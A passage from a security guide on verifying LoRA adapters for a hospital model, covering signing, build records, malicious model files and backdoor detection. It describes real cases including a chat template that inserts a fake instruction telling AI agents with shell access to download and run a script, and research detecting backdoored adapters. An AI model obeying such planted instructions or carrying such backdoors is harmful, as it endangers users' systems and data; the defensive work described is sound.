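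*modelDNA* describes a way to recover the recipe of a merged model. The method samples weights from each candidate parent and calculates which mixture best reproduces the merged model's sample. Its developers checked the results against merges with published recipes. They consider a false accusation worse than a missed relative. A registry owner should be equally careful and ask an author about an inferred parent rather than treat it as grounds for an accusation.

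The hospital could use methods like these to check that a merged model came from the base the integrator declared. They are less useful to someone who has only an adapter, which is not a complete model.

An adapter's weights can reveal which base model it belongs to. In *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, Kawamoto, Watanabe and Kera (2026) multiplied B by A for every adapted matrix and joined the entries into one long list per adapter. They compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. Adapters trained separately for the same task averaged 0.424 when they shared a base and about 0.0002 when they did not. The researchers attribute this difference to separately trained base models arranging their internal features in different orders, so the same kind of change appears in different matrix entries.

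In one experiment, researchers identified an unknown adapter's base by comparing the adapter with reference adapters from each candidate and choosing the base with the highest average similarity. The method was correct for all 168 adapters, even when the references came from other tasks. However, the candidates were seven separately trained versions of CLIP, a model that links images and text. The integrator faces a harder problem with Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which share most of their training according to Aharon and colleagues. Adapters for such closely related models may well point in similar directions, which the CLIP experiment did not test. A registry owner would also need reference adapters for every base version under consideration.

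Finding one particular adapter inside a merge is harder still. Kawamoto and colleagues combined two, four or seven adapters and compressed the result. Their detector perfectly distinguished merges that contained a known adapter from merges that simply left it out. In a harder test, they replaced the missing adapter with another trained separately on the same base and task. At a false positive rate of about 5%, the detector found only 52% of the merges that contained the known adapter.

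Other methods estimate what an adapter's author trained it on. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) presents a classifier that identifies the general subject of the training data for adapters of a single base model. It works better with the adapted model's outputs and internal activity than with statistics of the weights. *W2T* (2026) uses an adapter's weights to predict attributes of its training data and its likely test score. A tool of this kind might expose an author who falsely claimed to have used medical text, but it couldn't identify which hospital's records an author had used.

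If a seller keeps the weights secret, an auditor can compare only outputs. *Provenance Signatures for Low Rank Adaptations of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) considers a seller who passes off a LoRA-adapted image model as an unrelated model or as the unmodified base. The auditor can send requests and study the images but never sees the adapter. The integrator would be in a similar position if its vendor offered the German adapter only as a hosted service.

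### Fixing the download to a commit

The integrator's findings so far apply to the files as they were when it checked them. Hugging Face stores each model as a Git repository, a folder with a record of its changes. Each saved state, called a commit, has its own hash. The integrator should write down the commit hash before reading the card and configuration, and later download that commit. A label such as "main" or "v1" isn't reliable for this, because the owner can move it to different files.

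A name can also pass to a different owner. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025), researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described two ways this happens. In the simpler one, an organisation deletes its account and Hugging Face makes the name available again. A stranger then registers it and uploads a model under the old model name. Software that uses the old address stops working for a time, then loads the stranger's files.

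The other way begins when an organisation moves its models to a new account, perhaps after a merger or a change of name. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old addresses to the new ones, so users don't have to update their software. If the organisation then deletes the old account, a stranger can register its name and upload models at the old addresses. The redirects stop, and users get the stranger's files without any interruption.

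Saraf and Balassiano tried this on abandoned names that Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still listed in their model catalogues. They uploaded their own models under those names and, on both services, gained access to the computing environment that ran them. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim. The models they uploaded were complete models, but adapters use the same kind of address. An adapter's configuration file also contains its base model's address, so an integrator who fixes the adapter's commit but not the base's is still exposed.

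Google has fixed part of the problem. After the researchers reported it in February 2025, the company began scanning daily for models whose owners had disappeared and blocking their deployment on Vertex AI. In September 2025 Saraf and Balassiano wrote that the risk remained for anyone who fetches models by name alone, and Hugging Face does not appear to have announced a general fix since. Inactive accounts seem safer than deleted ones because Hugging Face neither removes them nor transfers their names, according to a reply in its forum thread *Claiming inactive username*. Deletions are common on the hub, though. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026) counted 5,069 deletions of hosted applications, rather than models, in 30 days in spring 2025.

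A fixed commit protects against both kinds of takeover. The stranger's repository won't contain the commit the integrator recorded, so the download fails instead of delivering the wrong files. But a failed download can stop the hospital's product from starting. For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano recommend scanning the files and then keeping a copy in storage the organisation controls, such as an internal registry. They also advise searching code for forgotten model names, including in default settings and comments.

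The registry owner should also record a hash of each file, so that anyone can check a copy without going back to the hub. Aharon and colleagues did this for their six candidate Llama adapters. These hashes identify the files, but showing who made them requires signatures. For the summarising adapter, the registry entry should also state how someone confirmed who published it, which commit of the base model it needs, what the author disclosed about the data and licence, and which facts nobody could establish.

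## Using signatures and build records, and knowing what they prove

The hashes in the registry entry let the integrator detect any change to a file after the first download, but not one made earlier, such as by an intruder at the hub. To detect an earlier change, the integrator needs a digital signature from the adapter's author.

### Hashes and signatures

With a modern hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so if the hub page lists an adapter's hash, an intruder who replaces the adapter can replace the listed hash as well.

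A signature uses a pair of keys to help people detect an altered file. The author keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software uses the private key to compute a signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. An intruder can't produce a matching signature for an altered file without the private key. The person checking still has to know that the public key belongs to the author and not the intruder.

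An adapter folder holds several files. If the author signed each one separately, someone could pair the signed weights from one release with the signed configuration from another. The Model Signing (OMS) specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, avoids this by covering the whole folder with one signature. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that works with any type of model file, so authors can use it for adapters too.

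### Signing the German adapter

Suppose the vendor signs its German adapter with Sigstore, a service that lets people sign software without looking after long-term keys. The documentation for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the tool that implements OMS, describes roughly these steps:

1. The vendor puts the finished weights, configuration, tokenizer and model card in one folder. The tool lists every file in it, apart from Git's own bookkeeping files.
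2. The tool hashes each file and writes the file names and hashes into a list, called the manifest. The setting that switches an adapter from α/r to α/√r is in the configuration file, so changing it would change that file's hash.
3. An employee logs in through Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a short-lived key to that login, and the tool signs the manifest with the key.
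4. Sigstore records the signing in a public log that accepts new entries but doesn't allow anyone to alter old ones.
5. The tool saves the manifest, signature and certificate in a separate file, which the vendor publishes beside the adapter. The adapter's own files stay as they were.

The vendor can also have an automated release process sign the adapter, in which case the certificate names that process instead of a person. Companies that don't want to use the public service can run a private copy of Sigstore or sign with their own keys.

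### Verifying it

The integrator downloads the adapter and the signature file, then tells the tool which identity to expect and which company handled the login. The tool checks that the certificate has that identity, that the signature matches the manifest and that the log records the signing. It then hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with those in the manifest.

Verification fails if a file has been changed, removed or added. Sigstore's *Releases* page lists an option to ignore files outside the manifest. This is convenient for a folder with stray files, but it would also let through a script that someone had added to a signed adapter.

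The expected signing identity has to come from outside the hub, because impostors can also sign what they publish. The person who published the fake Open-OSS/privacy-filter could have signed it with an ordinary Google account. Verification would then have succeeded for anyone who copied the expected identity from the fake's page. For the German adapter, the integrator can ask the vendor to state its signing identity in the contract.

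An intruder who can't forge a signature might delete it instead. This works if the integrator accepts unsigned adapters, so the registry should record which publishers normally sign their files and reject any from them that are unsigned. An intruder could also put back an older version of the adapter that has a genuine signature and a known fault. The signature check would succeed, but the old files wouldn't match the hashes in the registry entry.

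*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the AI security industry coalition CoSAI, recommends verifying a model right after download and ideally again just before software loads it. By the time the hospital's product starts, the adapter may have spent months in the internal registry, where someone could have replaced it.

### What a valid signature shows

A valid signature shows that the files are unchanged since someone in control of the named identity signed them, not that they are safe. A vendor could unknowingly sign a backdoored adapter, and the signature would still pass every verification step.

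A valid signature also doesn't prove that the identity's rightful owner made it. According to Sigstore's *Security model*, the certificate service accepts a valid login token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof that someone owns an identity. A thief who took over the employee's account could therefore sign as the vendor. The log would contain the false signing, but the vendor would notice only if it monitored the log, as Sigstore advises signers to do.

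The signature also proves nothing about what happened before signing. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible because an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and its publication. In describing model signing, Google (2025) similarly assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure.

Despite these limits, a signature means the integrator no longer has to trust the hub to deliver the right files. After the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, for example, an organisation could have used an author's earlier signature to check even an adapter whose hash it had not recorded.

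### Who signs and who verifies

Nvidia runs the largest signing programme among the publishers discussed here, but its accounts of the coverage differ. Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue, a hub for models and other AI software, since March 2025. Its *Model Signature Verification* refers to all models published to the catalogue, while its description of its security process says only that signing has started, with complete coverage as an eventual goal. Customers should therefore look for the "Signed" badge on the particular version they want.

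The signature is Nvidia's even if another company trained the model. In one of Nvidia's examples, the badge appears on a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. A valid signature there shows that Nvidia published those files, but doesn't prove that Meta released them in that form.

Nvidia's ready-made containers for running models compare checksums (simple hashes) of the files they download, but customers have to verify the signatures themselves. Under Nvidia's instructions, they fetch the certificate from the catalogue's own server. Someone who took over that server could replace the model, signature and certificate together, so customers would be wise to save the certificate and reuse it.

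IBM signs some of its Granite models with Sigstore under the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com, and says it does so partly to get feedback. These signatures don't cover the many versions of Granite that other people have made.

Git lets people enter any name as the author of a commit, so Hugging Face lets authors sign their commits with their own keys, as *Signing commits with GPG* explains. An author uploads the public key to their account, and the hub then marks the signed commits "Verified". The badge shows that a commit was signed with a key on that account, but an impostor could get one with their own account and key.

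The hub also performs the check behind the badge, so the badge would be poor evidence after a breach of the hub. In an undated forum thread, *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user asked where to find other people's keys so they could check commits independently, and was told the hub didn't offer this yet.

The security overview in Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists commit signatures and malware scanning but not OMS. Authors can still upload an OMS signature as an ordinary file, and users can verify it without the hub's help. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, it will own both hubs and could extend its signing practice to Hugging Face's.

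Nvidia and IBM mention models but not adapters when they describe their programmes. The hospital's integrator will therefore probably find no OMS signature on the summarising adapter, and will probably get one for the German adapter only if it asks the vendor.

### Records of how an adapter was made

An attestation is a signed statement about a file. The in-toto framework gives attestations a common structure: the file's hash, the type of claim and the claim's details. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that SLSA, a set of standards for secure software builds, uses this structure to record how a file was produced. For the summarising adapter, a build record could contain the base model's commit, hashes of the training data and script, the settings, and the service that ran the training.

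How much a build record proves depends on who signs it. If the university group writes and signs the record itself, it is much like a signed model card. Readers know who made the claims and that nobody has edited them since, but the group could still have made a mistake or lied. A record is stronger evidence if the training service generates and signs it, because the group then has less opportunity to misreport what happened.

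*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of such a service. A developer submits the data, model and settings, and the service trains the model, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the record. In the researchers' tests, it reliably detected unauthorised changes to these files and added negligible delay. To stop developers from falsifying the record, the service doesn't let them run their own code. It supports only classification and regression (predicting categories and numbers) in the TensorFlow software framework, so the university group couldn't use it to train an adapter for a language model.

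AICert, another system the same researchers describe, comes closer to what adapter authors need. It supports fine-tuning inside one fixed software container and uses a security chip in the computer to tie the settings and data hashes to the resulting weights. A separate Sigstore project generates SLSA records for models trained through GitHub's or Google's automated build services.

Even an accurate build record doesn't show that the training data was harmless, because a service would hash a poisoned dataset the same way as a clean one. The record becomes useful if someone later discovers the poisoning, since the registry owner can then search for every adapter trained on that dataset.

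According to CoSAI, authors and testers can also sign claims about a model's properties, such as its test scores. An independent tester could sign a statement that the summarising adapter passed a set of safety questions on a specific commit of the base model. The integrator would have to decide whether to trust the tester, and the result would apply only to that adapter on that commit.

### AI bills of materials

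An AI bill of materials lists a system's components in a form that software can search. The two main formats are SPDX 3.0, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP. Both began as ways to list ordinary software components and now have fields for models, datasets, training settings and known limitations.

A short CycloneDX record for the summarising adapter might look like this, with invented names and shortened hashes:

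```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.6",
  "metadata": {
    "component": {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "clinical-note-summaries",
      "version": "7c1e09...",
      "licenses": [{"license": {"id": "Apache-2.0"}}],
      "components": [
        {"type": "file", "name": "adapter_model.safetensors",
         "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "b41f..."}]},
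        {"type": "file", "name": "adapter_config.json",
         "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "09ac..."}]}
      ],
      "properties": [
        {"name": "base_model", "value": "example/base-8b"},
        {"name": "base_model_relation", "value": "adapter"},
        {"name": "base_model_revision", "value": "e52d..."},
        {"name": "lora_rank", "value": "16"},
        {"name": "lora_alpha", "value": "16"}
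      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The version is the adapter's commit on the hub. The facts that matter most for an adapter are at the end, under "properties", a free-form list for anything without its own field. The integrator made up the last three names in that list, so another company's software wouldn't recognise them.

Published examples already differ on more basic points. The template in *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) gives a model the type "ai-model" instead of "machine-learning-model", so a search for one term would miss models labelled with the other. The template helpfully records the model's precision and whether it is quantized, but it also uses a free-form property for this.

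Few people write these records by hand. *ALOHA* (D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that takes the name of a Hugging Face model, reads its card and metadata, and fills in a CycloneDX record. It copies the base model's name into the free-form list, as in the example. The researchers tried it on 312 models, each with at least 100 downloads and 100 likes. It found a licence for 91% of them, a description for 43% and training datasets for 28%. Of the missing facts, 78% weren't on the card, and nearly all the rest were in sections where the tool didn't look for them.

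ALOHA can only repeat what the author published. As Vandendriessche and colleagues point out, it doesn't observe the training, so it can't detect a substituted model. Its output is evidence of what the hub page contained on a certain day.

OWASP has a similar generator that also scores each record for completeness. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman ran it on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each (*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, 2026). The average score was 54 out of 100, and no model scored above 69. Nearly every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions contained more than placeholder text.

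The generator probably caused some of these gaps. It found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models, whereas ALOHA found one for about a quarter of a smaller sample of more popular models. An integrator who receives a generated record should read the fields that matter to them and ignore the overall score.

*AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) produces SPDX records from the developer's training logs and code as well as from hubs. A language model writes the descriptive fields. The researchers rated 91% of 124 fields from eight projects as perfect or good, but the language model sometimes invented details. Someone should check the descriptive fields before signing the record, since the signature would protect any invented details too.

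Nocera, Romano and colleagues (2026), in *Are AIBOMs Welcome?*, offered ready-made versions of these records to popular Hugging Face repositories through 278 proposed changes. Few publishers accepted, although individuals were more likely to accept than organisations. The integrator will probably have to generate its own record for the summarising adapter and correct it by hand.

### Why merging breaks the chain

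Suppose both adapters have valid signatures and the integrator merges them into the base model. The merge produces new weight files whose hashes don't match anything the university group or the vendor signed. Both signatures are still valid for the original adapters, but neither author has seen or signed the merged model. Quantizing the result changes the files again. CoSAI says that anyone who derives a model from another, including by quantization, must generate a new signature for it.

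If the integrator only signed the merged files, the hospital would know who delivered them but not what went into them. A bill of materials could list the two adapters, but not how the integrator combined them. The integrator therefore needs to issue a build record as well, with at least these entries:

| Item | Entry for the hospital's model |
|---|---|
| Base model | Name, commit and file hashes |
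| Summarising adapter | Name, commit and file hashes; a note that it had no signature |
| German adapter | Version and file hashes; the identity that signed it and the date of verification |
| Weights | 0.7 for summarising, 0.3 for German |
| Method | The merging method, the tool and its version, and the random seed if the method uses one |
| Precision | The number format during the merge and any quantization afterwards |
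| Result | A hash of every file in the merged model |
| Signer | The integrator's signing identity |

The record links the merged model to its inputs, so the hospital can trace the German adapter back to its vendor. The summarising adapter's signed history starts with the integrator, because the adapter's author signed nothing. The integrator shouldn't hide this gap by describing the whole model as "signed".

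The hospital can test whether the record is true if it can get the base model and both adapters. If the integrator merged the adapters by adding the weighted products of their matrices to the base weights, the hospital can subtract the base weights and those weighted products from the merged weights. The remainder should be zero in every matrix, apart from small rounding errors. A larger remainder would mean that the record is wrong or that someone changed the weights in another way. The hospital could also repeat the merge with the same tool, but it should compare the numbers as well as the hashes, because different hardware can round differently and so produce a different hash. If the vendor's licence doesn't let the hospital have the German adapter, an outside auditor could do the calculation.

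Some integrators keep the adapters as separate files and add their effects while the model runs. The original signatures still match the files in use, which makes verification easier. But the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 are now settings in the serving software, and neither author's signature covers them. Someone could change them to 0.2 and 0.8 and alter every summary, and every signature check would still pass. The integrator should also sign a record of these settings, and the serving software should refuse to start if its settings don't match the record.

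## Checking the files for code that runs on loading

Loading an adapter can run code on the integrator's computer, even if the adapter is correctly signed. The integrator has to rule this out before testing the adapter's behaviour, because those tests require loading the files.

### Why pickle can run code and safetensors cannot

Pickle is Python's general method for saving objects to a file and, according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the default format for model weights in PyTorch. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python follows them when it loads the file. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls it with values from the file. A normal weights file uses these instructions to rebuild tables of numbers, but Python will import almost any function on the computer the same way, including functions that start other programs.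 A malicious file can start a program and then rebuild the weights as usual, so the adapter works and the user notices nothing.

Pickle is still common. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created in the year to June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found pickle files in 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, Nvidia and IBM. PEFT now saves adapters in a safer format, safetensors, but many older adapters have a pickle file named adapter_model.bin.

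A safetensors file contains no instructions for the loader to execute. Its header lists each matrix's name, size, number format and position, and the rest of the file is the numbers themselves, which the loader copies into memory. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, says that the loader rejects a file whose matrices don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append a program to the end.

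A model file saved as plain data can still run code when it is loaded. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro et al., 2025) studied Keras and Skops, two tools that save a model's structure as text, and found six flaws that let a model file run code, mostly because the loaders turned names in the text into working functions. Safetensors avoids this problem by storing only numbers, so the rest of what a model needs must come from other files.

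### What safetensors leaves uncovered

A configuration file can direct the loader to Python files in the same repository. This is useful for new model designs that standard software can't yet run. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs such code only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* that the code then has the same privileges as any other Python program on the computer. They analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five platforms.

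An ordinary LoRA adapter needs no code of its own, because the PEFT library already has the code to apply it. Its base model might need custom code, though, and some loaders fetch the base model automatically, so the integrator has to check both repositories.

The chat template is also a small program. A malicious one may try to break out of the template software and run commands on the server. Transformers runs templates in a sandbox that blocks this, but some other servers don't. Even without breaking out, a template can do harm by adding text that the user never sees. In the hospital's tool, it could add an instruction to leave allergies out of every summary, and no check of the weights would find it.

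Finally, a repository may include helper scripts for people to run themselves, as the fake Privacy Filter did.

### The Diffusers flaws

Leaving trust_remote_code off protects users only if the software always enforces the setting, and Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image, video and audio models, did not. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) traced several flaws to the way the library loaded a model in two steps. The library first fetched the configuration file, checked for custom code and stopped if it found any that the user had not allowed. It then fetched the remaining files and selected the code to load again, without repeating the check.

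The library could therefore run code that it had not checked. The two steps used different rules to recognise custom code, so the second could load a file that the first had missed. The repository's owner could also change the files between the two requests. If the user loaded a copy already on their own computer, the library skipped the first step.

The flaws are CVE-2026-44827, CVE-2026-45804 and CVE-2026-44513. They affect versions of Diffusers before 0.38.0, which Hugging Face released on 30 April 2026, according to Zaban and Shani. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* explains that the new version makes the check at the moment of loading. For users who can't upgrade at once, the maintainers recommend searching a local copy for unexpected Python files before loading it, The Hacker News reported.

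Pinning the commit would have prevented the change between requests, because both would have fetched the same version, but it would not have helped with the mismatched rules. Zaban and Shani also reported a related flaw in Transformers, which could fetch code from a newer commit than the configuration it had just read. That flaw affects only users who have allowed custom code.

An organisation can repeat the Diffusers mistake on a larger scale if a reviewer approves an adapter on the hub's website and the server later downloads it by name instead of loading the reviewer's copy.

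### The November 2026 scan of Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. They had 2,428 downloads by the next day, though fewer people than that may have downloaded them. All five were complete models in GGUF, a format mainly for people who run models on their own computers. A GGUF file holds the weights, settings and chat template together.

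Two of the models came from the account Mir2k. Each had a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that loading software ignores. The chat templates were clean at first, but days later the account replaced them with versions that made the models begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start the program if the user ran it. The other three models, from a second account, used only the template. When a user's message contained a common phrase, the template inserted a fake instruction for any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

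ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) reports that loading these files did no harm by itself and that antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert. A safetensors adapter can't hide a program in the same place, but its folder can contain a malicious template.

Düzgün read 572,184 chat templates and looked for extra data at the end of GGUF files, without running any model. This method could not detect a backdoor in the weights, because a backdoored model's weights are ordinary-looking numbers in the usual places. The count of five therefore cannot be used to estimate how many models have hidden behaviour.

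In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) ran 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026 and recorded what each one made the computer do. They found 41 malicious models, two of which they describe as real-world malware, and none among 40,000 models on two other hubs.

One of the two was disguised as a set of LoRA weights. When loaded, it collected details of the computer, including its environment variables (settings that often hold passwords on servers), and sent them to outside addresses. The supposed weights were in .bin files, so a registry that accepted only safetensors would have rejected them.

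### Credential theft through a configuration file

ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that the software company JFrog made public on 24 November 2026. That day, a new account published a fake Llama model whose configuration file pointed the loader to malicious Python files. These files collected passwords and keys from the server and uploaded them to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. The attacker also put the same code in two pickle files.

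An AI agent had built the model and tested it on its own machine, so the first secrets stolen came from that machine. Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights, so pickle scanners had nothing to examine, and the hub showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no evidence of a real victim.

Current default settings would have blocked the first model. Transformers doesn't run a repository's Python files without permission, and PyTorch 2.6 and later open pickle files with a restricted loader that accepts only tensors and a few simple types.

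A firewall that allowed traffic only to Hugging Face would have let the stolen passwords out. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) had already described a separate attack that stored stolen data in private datasets on the hub. A server that loads models may need to download from Hugging Face, but it rarely needs permission to upload.

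### What the hub's scanners check

Hugging Face scans every file in a repository at each commit, according to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*. The page describes no separate treatment for adapters, so an adapter apparently gets the same scans as any other model. Several scanners contribute to the result:

- ClamAV is a general antivirus program. Hugging Face's older documentation warns that it doesn't cover pickle attacks, but Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, has since added detection for common pickle-based files.
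- PickleScan lists the functions that a pickle file imports and flags suspicious ones.
- Protect AI and JFrog supply commercial scanners for model files. JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds, because code in a weights file isn't always malicious, as Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* explains.
- VirusTotal (2025), a service that collects results from many security tools, announced in October 2025 that it was connecting its analysis to the hub.

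The hub then displays the most severe result as its overall label. Digregorio and colleagues tested these labels by uploading their own malicious files, with Hugging Face's permission. The hub labeled two Skops files "Safe", although none of the scanners supported that format, and labeled some harmless Keras models "Unsafe". In the same study's survey, 39 of the 53 experienced users said they would feel more comfortable loading models from a hub with scanners.

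Qin and colleagues found that false alarms were common on real models too. Of the 8,859 pickle files with a scan result, the hub had labelled 5,840 safe, 2,998 "caution" and 21 unsafe. The researchers inspected all 21 files labelled unsafe and found them harmless. Another 685 pickle files had no valid result. A missing badge can mean that a scan is still pending or has failed, so it doesn't show that a file is safe.

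Scanners also miss real attacks. Ali and Case ran four of them on their 41 malicious models. PickleScan detected 56%, ModelScan 29%, Fickling 80% and ModelAudit 93%. These figures leave out any malicious models that Ali and Case's own tool had missed. To look for missed models, they ran the four scanners on 10,000 of the models and got 565 alarms. Manual inspection confirmed 8 malicious models, of which their tool had caught 5. At that rate, a registry owner who investigated every alarm would find about one real attack for every 70 alarms, and would probably soon stop investigating them.

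### An intake routine for files

Rather than sort good pickle files from bad ones, the registry owner can refuse most of what could run code. For the summarising adapter, the integrator's platform team could follow these steps in order:

1. Download the recorded commit to an isolated machine that holds no passwords, keys or patient data. Fetch the files without loading them, and compare their hashes with the registry entry.
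2. Accept only file types on a short list, like the one in the table below. Check each file's contents as well as its name, because Digregorio and colleagues found that PickleScan skipped a malicious pickle file when its name had an unfamiliar ending.
3. Reject custom code. Search the configuration for entries that point to code or to another repository, and leave trust_remote_code off. Apply the same rule to the base model. If the base model can't run without its own code, a reviewer must read that code and keep the approved copy in the internal registry.
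4. Convert pickle weights to safetensors, or ask the author for a safetensors copy. Conversion means opening the pickle file, so scan it first, disconnect the machine from the network and use PyTorch's restricted loader. An adapter's weights are only tables of numbers, so if the loader refuses the file, reject it. The converted file won't match the author's signature, so record both hashes and who did the conversion.
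5. Scan the whole folder with more than one scanner. Treat an error or a missing result as a failure, and a clean result as a sign only that the scanners recognised nothing.
6. Load the adapter with its base model on a machine that has no network access and no credentials. Record any attempt to start a program, read password files or open a connection.

| File in the folder | Decision |
|---|---|
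| Weights in safetensors | Accept |
| Configuration and tokenizer files in JSON | Accept after the search in step 3 |
| Chat template, including one inside a tokenizer file | Accept if it matches the base model's reviewed template; otherwise read it line by line |
| Model card, licence and signature | Accept, but don't run any commands they suggest |
| Weights in pickle | Hold for conversion |
| Python files, scripts and programs | Reject |
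| Anything else | Hold until someone can explain why the adapter needs it |

The last step can be quick. Ali and Case's tool, which also runs models and records their behavior, took a median of 12.3 seconds per model. But malicious code that waits for a certain date or input may do nothing during the trial, so the hospital's live servers need tight network limits too, and they should not have permission to upload to the hub.

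The team should repeat every step when the author publishes a new commit, even if only the template has changed. A check of Mir2k's templates on the day of upload would have found nothing wrong.

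## Screening a single adapter for hidden behaviour

The file checks can't detect a backdoor in the summarising adapter's weights. To look for one, the integrator can either examine the weights without running the model, or run the adapter on its base model with test inputs and watch for odd changes in the output.

A detector that examines an adapter's weights doesn't require anyone to guess the trigger or the harm, and the simplest kind takes under a second per adapter. But it works by comparison, so someone must first collect adapters for the same base model that are known to be clean, and most methods also require backdoored ones. A behavioural test can work with far fewer examples, but the tester must guess roughly what the trigger looks like and decide in advance what counts as a bad answer.

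In 2020, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, started TrojAI, a programme on hidden behaviour in AI models. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that weight analysis worked best on smaller models with reference sets available, and became much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion, working backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the backdoor, was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, but it takes much more computing.

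### How researchers score a detector

A detector scores each adapter and flags those above a threshold. The threshold affects both recall, which is the share of backdoored adapters flagged, and the false positive rate, which is the share of harmless adapters flagged.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. It does not depend on a threshold. Suppose three clean adapters score 1, 2 and 4, and three backdoored ones score 3, 5 and 6. The backdoored adapter scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. An AUC of 1 means every backdoored adapter scores above every clean one, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 0 means every backdoored adapter scores below every clean one.

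A high AUC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. In the example, a threshold of 4.5 flags two backdoored adapters and no clean ones. If a change in the adapters' settings added 10 to every score, the AUC would still be 0.89, but the same threshold would flag all six adapters.

### Twenty numbers from an adapter's weights

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reduces an adapter to 20 numbers. These come only from the attention step in the 21st layer, which determines how much each token draws on the others. A LoRA adapter can modify each of the four matrices used in this step: the query, key, value and output projections.

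A correction of rank 16 is a sum of up to 16 independent patterns. The strength of each pattern is a singular value. For each projection, the researchers compute five statistics:

- the strength of the strongest pattern
- the overall size of the correction, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries
- the strongest pattern's share of the total strength
- the entropy of the shares, which is high if the patterns are about equally strong
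- the kurtosis of the correction's entries, which is high if a few entries are far larger than the rest.

Suppose one rank-4 correction has singular values of 5, 5, 5 and 5, and another has 17, 1, 1 and 1. Both sum to 20, but the strongest pattern accounts for 25% of the total in the first and 85% in the second, and the entropy is 1.39 in the first and 0.59 in the second. The researchers expected backdoored adapters to look more like the second, because a rule that links one trigger to one response is simple and may dominate the correction.

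Logistic regression then puts the 20 numbers on a common scale, multiplies each by a factor learned from labelled examples, adds the results and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. The researchers set the threshold for classifying an adapter as backdoored in the gap between the highest clean score and the lowest backdoored score in a validation set.

Three models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B, each had a separately trained detector. Each detector correctly classified all 100 of its test adapters, 50 clean and 50 backdoored.

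The researchers made all of these adapters themselves. For each model, they used 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters to build the detector. The clean ones came from eight public datasets, on tasks such as following instructions, answering questions and writing code. The test adapters were new, but they came from four of the same eight datasets, and their backdoors were of the same two kinds. The perfect score is therefore good evidence that the detector recognises further examples of backdoors like the ones it learned from, but it was not tested on other kinds of backdoor or on adapters from a hub.

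The most useful statistic also differed between models. On Llama, kurtosis alone had an average AUC of 0.98 across the four projections. On Gemma, its average was 0.79, and entropy did best at 0.82. A registry owner therefore can't reuse one model family's detector on another. Some LoRA adapters also modify only the query and value projections, which would leave the detector with nothing to measure for the other two.

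### PEFTGuard and unfamiliar attacks

*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier detector that learns which features indicate a backdoor instead of relying on chosen statistics. The team assembled 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters and trained neural networks to distinguish them using the full corrections each adapter makes to the model's weights. For a Llama model with 7 billion weights, the input is 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or more than a billion numbers per adapter.

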